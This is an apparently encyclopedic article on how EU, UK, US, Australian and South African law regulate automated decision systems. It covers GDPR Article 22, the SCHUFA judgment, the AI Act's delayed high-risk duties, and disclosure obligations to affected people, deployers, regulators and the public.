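# Transparency and human oversight requirements for automated decision systems in law

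## What automated decision systems are and which laws govern them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, ranking or recommendation on which someone else bases a decision. Banks, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use these systems to handle more cases than their staff could read. Since the 1970s, legislators, first in Europe and later elsewhere, have attached two duties to these systems. The first is transparency, which requires the organisation to disclose something about the system or the decision to a stated audience, such as the person concerned or a regulator. The second is human involvement, which can mean human intervention, where a person reviews a single decision when the one affected asks for it, or human oversight, where assigned staff have an ongoing ability to monitor, override or stop the system.

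### Four examples

A credit agency such as Germany's SCHUFA collects records of a person's loans, accounts and missed payments, and its software uses them to compute the probability that the person will repay a loan. The agency sells this score to banks, which consider it when deciding whether to lend.

To check for benefits fraud, a welfare agency compares claimants' files with tax, housing or employment records and flags files that look irregular. The Dutch government did this with SyRI, a system that linked data from several public bodies to pick out people for investigation. A flag determines whom an inspector visits. It does not itself withdraw a benefit, but in harsher designs the agency stops payment until the claimant has cleared the matter up.

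Ride-hailing and delivery platforms use software that checks cancellations, customer ratings and location data for signs of cheating and closes a worker's account when it finds a matching pattern. The worker may find out only when they try to log in, and often no one on staff has looked at the case by then.

The last example is a tool that filters job applicants. An employer receives a thousand applications for one post, and the tool scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter opens only the first fifty applications, so the other 950 go unread without having been formally rejected.

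All four fit the definition, but some laws apply only when no person takes a meaningful part in the decision, while others also cover any output that strongly influences it.

### Hand-written rules and learned models

Any of these examples could use one of two kinds of software. In the first kind, people write every condition themselves. A lender might program its system to refuse a loan if monthly income is below €1,500 or if the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Anyone who has the text of the rule can trace a refusal to its cause, though the rule may still be a bad one. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to demand money back from welfare recipients, but many of the debts did not exist. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, so people with irregular earnings seemed to have under-reported them.

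A learned model takes its rule from past cases. The developer gathers files with a known outcome, say 100,000 old loans marked as repaid or defaulted, and chooses which facts about each borrower the model may use. A common method, logistic regression, turns those facts x₁, x₂ and so on into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A training procedure adjusts the weights w until the probabilities fit the past outcomes as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the software inserts that person's facts, obtains, say, p = 0.08, and compares the result with a cut-off set by the bank's staff. A clerk can read a model with ten weights, one per fact. Larger models contain millions of weights, and the clerk could not learn from reading them why this applicant failed.

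Learned systems also depend on people's choices of the outcome to predict, the facts to use and the cut-off. A hiring tool trained on earlier recruitment predicts whom managers used to choose, which may differ a good deal from who did the job well.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both kinds of system when they process personal data. The EU's AI Act applies only to an "AI system", which must infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The lender's income rule above therefore falls under the GDPR but probably not the AI Act.

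However, a system can fall under the Act even if people wrote its rules, because the Act requires inference, whether or not the system learned from data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which revised the Act in July 2026, added a list of system types for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded by hand, have their own code on that list, next to the codes for machine learning.

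### Who holds which role

The AI Act divides responsibility for the hiring tool between a provider and a deployer. The provider is the software company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the employer that uses the tool on its applicants. The Act also covers providers outside the EU, such as in California or Bangalore, if they sell the tool in the EU or if an employer in the EU uses its output.

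Data protection law assigns duties by a separate test. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, which here is normally the employer. The software company is then a processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions. If it also uses the CVs to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use because it is pursuing its own purpose. The job applicant is the "data subject" in the GDPR and the "affected person" in the AI Act.

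A bank that builds its own scoring model and uses it on its own customers is provider, deployer and controller at once. In the hiring case, the employer and the software company split these roles. The applicant's claims are mainly against the employer, who may know little about how the tool ranks people. The software company knows far more but in most cases has no dealings with the applicant.

### How the two duties arose

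In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link administrative files through a single personal number. The outcry led to the law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and liberties, which already included both human oversight and transparency requirements. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human conduct on automated processing that profiled the person. Public authorities and private bodies could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them.

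The European Community took up the French idea in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 granted people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and rest solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 12 added a right to know the logic of that processing. In its amended proposal of 1992, the European Commission had warned that a human decision-maker may give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. Psychologists call this deference to machines automation bias. Article 15, however, covered only decisions in which the machine acted alone, and this mismatch between the concern and the rule remains in European law.

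The GDPR replaced the Directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 also covers processing that does not evaluate personal aspects, which the Directive's rule did not. Where Article 22 allows a controller to automate a decision, the controller must at least offer human intervention and let the person express their view and contest the outcome. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties before a system makes any decisions, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

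Legislators and scholars have defended these duties on several grounds, not all of which support the same duty. One argument, based on dignity, is that a person's conduct should not be judged without a human being considering that person. If so, people are owed human involvement even where it makes decisions less accurate. Critics answer that a clerk who rushes through a checklist does not consider the person either.

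The argument from error is more conditional. A faulty rule repeats its mistake in every case, as Robodebt did, and a reviewer can stop it, but this justifies review only if reviewers catch more mistakes than they introduce. Discrimination is the third ground. The European Union used it again in 2026, giving the example of biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools that can effectively keep certain groups from public services. Disclosure to regulators may do more against discrimination than human review, because a reviewer sees one file at a time and cannot observe a pattern across thousands. Contestation, the last ground, is the only one of the four that needs both disclosure and human review. To challenge a decision, a person has to know that it was automated and roughly why it went against them, and someone must have the power to change it.

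### The main instruments and their dates

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Its Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025 and takes effect in stages, according to the UK government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* guidance. Section 80, on automated decision-making, came into force on 5 February 2026 under the UK government's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026). Decisions taken before that day remain subject to the old safeguards. *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the new regime as permitting automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve special category data, such as health or ethnicity.

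Colorado passed the first broad American statute on high-risk AI in 2024 and then repealed it before it took effect. The original law was due to start on 30 June 2026, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, and critics had attacked its breadth and its cost to business. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) links the change to federal pressure, including a task force set up to challenge state AI laws. The new act is due to start on 1 January 2027. Skadden says this depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, while according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

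The table uses 4 December 2026 as its reference date. On that date, the recast Consumer Credit Directive has applied for two weeks, the Australian duty takes effect in six days, and the Californian and Colorado duties take effect in four weeks.

| Instrument | Scope | Who bears the duty | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Processing of personal data, with a special rule for solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects | Controllers | 25 May 2018 |
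| AI Act (EU), as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | AI systems on the EU market or with output used there; strictest duties for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | In general 2 August 2026; high-risk duties 2 December 2027 (uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit) and 2 August 2028 (products in Annex I) |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 | Consumer loans, including automated checks of creditworthiness | Lenders, through national law | 20 November 2026 |
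| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Controllers | 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | Significant decisions about consumers, a term that includes workers and job applicants | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy act | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Consequential decisions about consumers that the technology materially influences | Businesses that use the technology for such decisions | 1 January 2027, on the conditions above |
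| Privacy Act 1988 (Australia), as amended in 2024 | Decisions by a computer program, or with its substantial help, that could significantly affect a person | Government agencies and businesses under the Act | 10 December 2026 |

### The 2026 delay and the right to an explanation

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its high-risk duties on hiring, credit and public benefits. The European Union has since postponed them because the technical standards for complying with them were late and many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, supports the second reason. It lists five countries that had formally notified a contact point for AI supervision and three more whose notifications awaited a final national decision.

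The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, the human oversight requirement and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover Article 86, which gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer after a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III. An online edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, lists 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The amending Regulation changes neither the article nor that date, so the right already exists on paper.

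It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. Being listed in Annex III is not enough, since Article 6(3) excludes listed systems that pose no significant risk. A rejected job applicant could answer that Annex III already applies and plainly covers recruitment, and that legislators who postponed three sections by number would have included Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it.

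That answer partly overcomes the first obstacle but does very little to overcome Article 111(2). Under that article, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that reached the market before the high-risk rules begin only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Every hiring tool in use in 2026 reached the market before that date, 2 December 2027, so an employer who uses one is not yet bound by Article 86. The new timetable therefore delays the right's practical effect, even though its formal date is unchanged. On this reading, nobody can rely on the right before 2 December 2027, and after that date people can rely on it only against deployers of new or significantly redesigned systems. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

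Private systems have no such final date. Under recital 39 of the amending Regulation, the exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a company that has sold one copy of its filter by November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new employers afterwards. The recital contains no test for whether retraining a model on fresh data is a significant change in design, which will be the main question for learned systems.

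Article 26(11) obliges deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but that duty has a grace period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. Applicants who do not know that a tool ranked them have no reason to ask for an explanation. Until the high-risk rules begin, they have to rely on the GDPR, whose strongest rights depend on whether the employer's decision counts as solely automated.

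## When a decision counts as automated

Under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, people have a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The processing can include profiling, which here means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Whether a rejected job applicant can demand a human review depends on this provision.

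### The words of Article 22(1)

The GDPR does not define "decision". Under recital 71, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, a decision may include a "measure". The recital's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A controller can therefore make a decision without issuing a formal act. For example, a platform that locks a courier out of its app has made a decision about the courier even if it sends no notice. The wording leaves open whether an intermediate result, such as a score that a bank later consults, is also a decision.

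Regulators treat a decision as "solely" automated under Article 22 if nobody takes a meaningful part in it. They reject the literal reading, under which any human involvement would take a process outside the article, because a controller could then avoid the article by employing one clerk to press a button confirming each result. Work at the start of the process, such as typing a paper application into the system, does not count because the person doing it has no say in the outcome.

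A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example when an agency refuses housing benefit or a company cancels a contract. The 1995 Directive also covered decisions that "significantly" affected a person. The GDPR added "similarly" before that word, which suggests that the other effects must be about as serious as legal ones. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, gave examples in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), including decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university admission. In the group's view, most targeted advertising does not meet this threshold unless, for instance, the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability.

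Flags that trigger an investigation are a borderline case. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that a risk report from SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, significantly affected the private life of the person it named, although the report had no legal effect of its own. The court struck down the SyRI legislation under the right to private life, without deciding whether the report counted as an automated decision under Article 22.

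### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and the applicant never complains. If Article 22(1) only gives the applicant a right that they must invoke, the bank has done nothing wrong. If the article is a prohibition, the bank broke the law when it refused the loan, unless an exception applied, and a regulator can act without a complaint.

Luca Tosoni defended the first reading in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021). The wording and placement of Article 22 support it well. The article says "shall have the right" and is in the chapter on data subjects' rights, in the same section as the right to object. The legislators could have written a prohibition, as they did in Article 9 on special category data.

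The exceptions to Article 22(1) support reading it as a prohibition. One exception is the person's explicit consent, which a bank would not need if it could automate a decision whenever the applicant had not objected. The safeguards in Article 22(3), such as human intervention, apply only to decisions made under an exception, so on Tosoni's reading a person who has not objected would have less protection than one who has expressly agreed to the automation. People would also have to object to something they often do not know about. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question for practical purposes in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, where it described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke individually.

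### The three exceptions

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the controller may base the decision on special category data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and must have safeguards in place in either case.

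Most private controllers would like to rely on the contract exception, so the meaning of "necessary" matters a great deal. The Working Party took the strict view that an automated decision is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. It accepted, however, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may have no practical way to shortlist candidates without first sifting the applications automatically. This argument would be hard to make for a lender that receives forty applications a day.

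Germany uses the exception for legal authorisation to let insurers automate certain decisions on claims under binding fee scales for medical treatment. Recital 71 also mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion. Consent is of limited use because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and a job applicant who must accept an automated filter or withdraw has little freedom.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

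Under the standard test, set out in the Working Party's guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Controllers should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

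The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives two examples that help distinguish solely automated decisions from others. If a factory calculates each worker's pay from automatically monitored productivity and nobody considers the result, the pay decision is solely automated. If a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and a human resources manager reviews the record before issuing a warning, the decision is not solely automated, even though the warning is based on data collected by a machine. The manager could have looked at the same record and chosen not to act.

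Controllers have to prove that a meaningful human review took place. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had examined the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

The test is hard for outsiders to apply. A job description can show that a reviewer had authority, and a file can show that the relevant data were available, but there is little evidence of whether the reviewer weighed those data. The most accessible evidence is how often reviewers change the result, though a reviewer who always agrees may be not checking the results or may be working with a very accurate system. Experiments on how reviewers behave are relevant here, but courts have so far had to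 rely mainly on the controller's own records.

### Decisions made in several stages

The guidelines describe a process with one system, one reviewer and one outcome. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argued in *Is that your final decision?* (2021) that real processes are rarely this simple, and identified five complications.

Selective automation has the widest reach. An insurer's software might decide the clear claims and pass the doubtful ones to staff. Even if staff carefully examine half of all claims, a claimant whose claim the software rejected had no human involvement in their case. The insurer would pass if a court judged the process as a whole, but would fail for every claimant in the automated half if the court judged how each person was treated. Judging each person's treatment fits the wording of Article 22 better, since the article protects "the data subject" from "a decision" and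 does not regulate average practice.

It can also be unclear which step is the decision. A welfare file might pass through a risk score, a sorting step, a caseworker's assessment and a supervisor's signature, and any of these could count. It can be just as unclear whether a step's effects are significant. If a risk score sends 500 people to an inspector who clears 450 of them, a court could judge the score by its possible effects, which would make it significant for all 500, or by its actual effects, which would make it significant for far fewer.

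Software can also narrow the choice before a person makes it. A caseworker who sees only two of five support programmes on the screen can choose freely between those two, but the software has already ruled out the other three. Binns and Veale warned that focusing on the last step draws scrutiny away from earlier stages, where much of the outcome may be determined. They concluded that courts and regulators would find it hard to reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes. Two years later the Court of Justice had to determine which step counts as the decision in consumer credit.

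### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender rejected a loan applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it made no decisions itself and only supplied information on which lenders acted. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice, in case C-634/21, whether calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22.

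The Court held on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly, relying on the word "measure" in recital 71, and found that the term could include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated and was clearly profiling. The Wiesbaden judges had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the Court concluded that the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit. The ruling applies where the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

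This reading was meant to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal were a decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, so OQ could not use the GDPR's right of access to learn the logic of the automated decision from SCHUFA. The bank would owe her an explanation but could not give one, because it generally does not know how the agency computes its scores.

Under the judgment, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applied. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether the German data protection act's provision on scoring was a sufficient legal authorisation. They had already expressed serious doubts about it.

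Critics object that the test makes the legality of one body's conduct depend on what another body does with the result. SCHUFA may send the same score to two banks, one of which refuses everyone below a cut-off while the other reads the whole file. The score is then a decision at the first bank but only information at the second, and SCHUFA may not know which applies. The Court also did not set a threshold for "strongly". After the judgment, SCHUFA stated that most of its customers regarded the score as important but usually not as the only deciding factor. That would have mattered if the Court had read "solely" literally, but a bank can draw strongly on a score without relying on it alone.

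A further objection concerns the word "solely". A bank clerk is still involved in the process, but the Court placed the decision at an earlier point, where no clerk was present. Similar reasoning could apply wherever software produces an influential result for another organisation. Taken to its end, it would bring vendors of fraud checks and applicant rankings under Article 22, although many of them act as processors and have no dealings with the people concerned. The judgment gives some grounds for a limit, because the gap in protection that worried the Court arises when the score and the refusal come from different organisations. A bank that computes its own score already holds the information the applicant needs, so it may be enough to ask, as before, whether its clerks are meaningfully involved. Whether the Court would accept this limit is unsettled.

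### Triggers in other laws

The Data (Use and Access) Act added the regulators' test to the UK GDPR, so a decision is now solely automated in UK law if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, which could settle hard cases quickly but could also narrow the safeguards. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it.

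California's privacy regulations apply to technology that processes personal information to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Under the definition, technology does this unless a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by being a key factor in it. The state's privacy agency removed that part in 2025 after businesses objected.

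Colorado adopted the approach that California abandoned. Its 2024 act, since repealed, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, and its replacement covers systems whose outputs "materially influence" the decision. On the ordinary meaning of those words, human review does not take a decision outside the new act, because an output can influence even a careful reviewer.

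The Australian test is the widest of the group. It covers a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it, if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests. The government's explanatory memorandum describes the second case as software that is a key factor in a human's decision. The duty is correspondingly light, since the organisation only has to describe such uses in its privacy policy.

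South Africa stayed closest to the 1995 Directive. Section 71 of its Protection of Personal Information Act bars decisions with legal consequences or a substantial effect if they rest solely on automated processing intended to profile the person, for example their creditworthiness, health or conduct. The GDPR does not require that the processing be intended for profiling. Section 71 also protects companies and other legal persons, so a small firm can rely on it if software refuses the firm a loan.

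The EU has begun to drop "solely" in some fields. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, borrowers can request human intervention where a creditworthiness check "involves" automated processing. A borrower in OQ's position no longer has to show that a score played a determining role to get this right.

### Three test cases

A clerk at a lender who turns 300 scores a day into approvals or refusals has 96 seconds per application in an eight-hour day without breaks. No law sets a minimum time, and a simple file may need no more. But if the clerk sees only the score, or has never departed from it, the clerk's involvement fails the Working Party's, British and Californian tests. The lender could change the result by giving the clerk the full file, training and the authority to disagree, provided the clerk uses them. In Colorado and Australia, the law would still cover the lender after these changes.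 In South Africa the result is likely to be the same as in Europe, but a court there could still read "solely" literally and accept the clerk's signature as human involvement.

The second case is an employer's filter that removes applicants before a recruiter reads the remaining files. Under all of these laws, the removals count as automated decisions, because nobody considered those applicants and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. The employer cannot rely on the recruiter's careful reading of the other files, as Binns and Veale point out in discussing selective automation. The case is harder if the tool only ranks a thousand applicants and the recruiter stops reading after fifty. A person chose where to stop, but that choice was about the number of files and not about any of the 950 unread applicants, so the better view is that software alone decided their cases too.

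The third case is a caseworker who departs from the score in one case in ten. The caseworker evidently has the authority to disagree and uses it, so their own decision is probably not solely automated. If an outside agency supplied the score, SCHUFA also makes it relevant whether the caseworker "draws strongly" on it. The overall departure rate is not enough to settle this, because the Court relied on how often a poor score led to refusal. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, the score marks 200 for refusal, and the caseworker departs from it in 100. If all 100 departures are approvals of people whom the score marked for refusal, only half of the adverse scores lead to refusal. If all 100 are refusals of people whom the score favoured, every adverse score leads to refusal.

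The table applies only the triggers and assumes that each law otherwise covers the organisation and the kind of decision. This is not always true. California's act, for example, binds businesses but not welfare agencies, and it exempts personal information already subject to federal financial privacy law, which excludes much bank lending.

| Law | Trigger | Clerk with 300 scores a day | Filter before human reading | Caseworker who departs in one case in ten |
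|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No meaningful human involvement; or a score on which a third party draws strongly | Yes, unless the clerk really examines the files | Yes, for those removed | No for the caseworker's decision; possibly for an outside agency's score |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | Yes, unless the clerk really examines the files | Yes, for those removed | Probably not |
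| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, unless the clerk meets all three conditions | Yes, for those removed | No, if the caseworker meets all three conditions |
| Colorado | Output materially influences the decision | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Australia | Program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to it | Yes | Yes | Probably |
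| South Africa | Decision rests solely on processing intended to profile | Probably | Yes, if the filter profiles applicants | Probably not |

The laws differ most clearly on the third case. If a law applies only when no person is involved in the decision, an organisation can leave its scope by improving its review, which gives it a reason to improve the review but also to overstate what its reviewers do. A law that applies whenever the system influences the decision removes the reason to overstate, but the organisation bears the duties however good its reviewers are.

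### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The data protection part of the package is still under negotiation, unlike the AI Act part. The Commission's version drops the "right not to be subject". A decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only if it meets one of the three existing conditions. The contract condition would apply even if the controller could have decided by other means.

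The association European Digital Rights (EDRi) criticised both changes. Its *Beyond Simplification* describes the first as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions, and predicts that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The criticism of the wording is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that allows something "only where" a condition holds still forbids it everywhere else. Removing the word "right" would also end the argument that people have to invoke the rule themselves. The permissive wording may still influence how courts read borderline cases, and the article would no longer be among the rights that people can exercise, but it would forbid much the same decisions.

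The change to the necessity test goes further. The Working Party's reading requires a lender to explain why a less intrusive method, such as a decision by its staff, would not work, but the Commission's text would let the lender ignore that alternative. Only the decision whether to lend would then have to be necessary for the contract, and every lender has to make that decision. The contract exception would therefore cover almost any automated refusal, subject only to the safeguards that apply afterwards.

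The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, soon moved away from the new structure. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings, wrote several drafts, the first of which was the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. In April the Presidency explained its second draft in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). At the request of several member states, this draft kept a prohibition with limited exemptions and the "rights-based nature" of the present article.

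The looser view of necessity remained in the preamble. Under recital 38 of the 21 May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated solutions work equally well, the controller should choose the less intrusive one. This removes the comparison with a human decision, the main constraint in the Working Party's test.

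The articles of the same draft restore the right "not to be subject" to such decisions and put the exceptions in the same paragraph. They also make a small change to the contract exception. The GDPR requires the *decision* to be necessary for the contract, whereas the May draft requires "such processing" to be necessary. Read alone, those words would require the lender to justify the automation itself, which recital 38 largely excuses it from doing. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to resolve doubts, so each side would have a passage to cite.

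In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Presidency reported that it had produced five compromise texts by June and asked the member states' ambassadors to approve a negotiating mandate. The Council did not agree its position until 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor The Brussels Times's *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions automated decisions when summarising the position's changes to the GDPR. That would fit a text close to the present Article 22, but it does not establish what happened to recital 38.

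The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported on 24 November 2026, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), that negotiations could begin once it had. In March the heads of government asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of the year, which now looks unlikely for this one. Until the two institutions agree, the 2016 wording continues to apply as the Court read it in SCHUFA, and a lender that automates its refusals still has to explain why it could not have used a person.

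## Transparency: who must be told what

Laws on automated decision systems also require disclosure, but not all to the same recipient. A rejected applicant, the employer that used the hiring tool, a regulator and a journalist need different information. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, say a key question is who such systems should be more transparent to. European and Australian law together require disclosure to affected people, deployers, regulators and the general public.

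### Notice to affected people

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people how they process personal data about them. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person, for example through an application form, and requires the notice at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from another source, such as a credit agency, and allows the controller up to a month. If the controller makes automated decisions under Article 22, both articles also require it to say so and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person.

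A controller gives this notice before it makes any decision, so the notice can describe the system in general but cannot explain why a particular person was refused. A bank might write that software decides loan applications based on income, existing debts and missed payments, and refuses applicants who score below a cut-off. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the controller should explain the criteria in simple terms but does not have to disclose the full algorithm.

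One weakness of the scheme is that the controller itself judges whether its decisions are solely automated. If it wrongly believes that its clerks play a meaningful part, it will leave the automation out of its notice, and the applicant will have no reason to dispute that belief. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, makes the related point that Article 22's narrow conditions limit its practical use in making decisions more transparent.

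Article 26(11) of the AI Act avoids most of this problem. It applies to deployers of high-risk systems in Annex III that make decisions about people or assist in making them, so employers must tell applicants about a hiring tool even if a recruiter made the final choice. However, it requires less information, because deployers only have to tell people that they are subject to the system. Recital 93 adds the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding on their own. None of this applies before 2 December 2027.

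### Instructions to deployers

Employers can only tell applicants what they know about a system, so Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the measures for human oversight. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances in which using the system creates risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

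The instructions might state that the provider tested the hiring tool's rankings only on CVs in German and English, and that the tool ranks applicants with long career breaks less reliably. A recruiter who knows this can review those applications by hand. The article does not define how transparent a system must be, and it gives applicants no right to see the instructions.

### Documentation for regulators

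Regulators receive the most detailed information, though mostly on request. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before selling it and keep the file for ten years. The file covers the main design choices, the origin of the training data and the test results. Market surveillance authorities can also ask for the training data, and for the source code if other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle to disclosure here because officials must keep what they learn confidential.

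The GDPR requires controllers to carry out an impact assessment before they begin high-risk processing. The data protection authority can demand to see the assessment, but the controller does not have to publish it.

### Publication to everyone

The AI Act also creates a public EU database of the high-risk systems in Annex III. Providers must enter the system's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and its operating logic, and in most cases the instructions for use. Public authorities must register that they use a system, but private deployers need not, so an applicant could find a hiring tool in the database without learning which employers use it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. The EU did not postpone the registration duty in 2026, but the duty, like Article 86, depends on the high-risk classification and so has little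 effect yet.

The United States has required a simpler form of publication since 1974, when the Privacy Act obliged federal agencies to publish a notice before creating a new system of records about people. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in the professions, distinguishes this transparency about a system's existence and scope from that of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents on how an agency's systems work. Agencies must publish Privacy Act notices without being asked, but people have to suspect there is something to ask about before they make a Freedom of Information Act request.

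According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require disclosure of government algorithms, the lowest result for any of its indicators. Its examples of better practice include Canada's federal register of AI uses and a 2025 Colombian directive that requires public bodies to disclose theirs.

Australia requires disclosure in privacy policies instead of a register. From 10 December 2026, Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 require government agencies, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million and some smaller businesses to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use, what kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and what kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. The duty applies only if the decision could significantly affect an individual and the program uses that person's personal information.

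The Australian privacy regulator interprets the duty broadly in its guidance, which the law firm Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) summarises. A spreadsheet formula that ranks clients for aged care counts as a computer program. The duty applies to an employer that lets managers use an AI chat tool to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions, even though a manager reads the draft. An effect that would be trivial for most people may be significant for a child or a person with a disability.

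Organisations may group similar decisions in the policy, and the regulator advises against technical detail that would overwhelm the reader. A rejected applicant may therefore learn from the policy that the employer uses software to shortlist candidates, but not whether the software rejected them.

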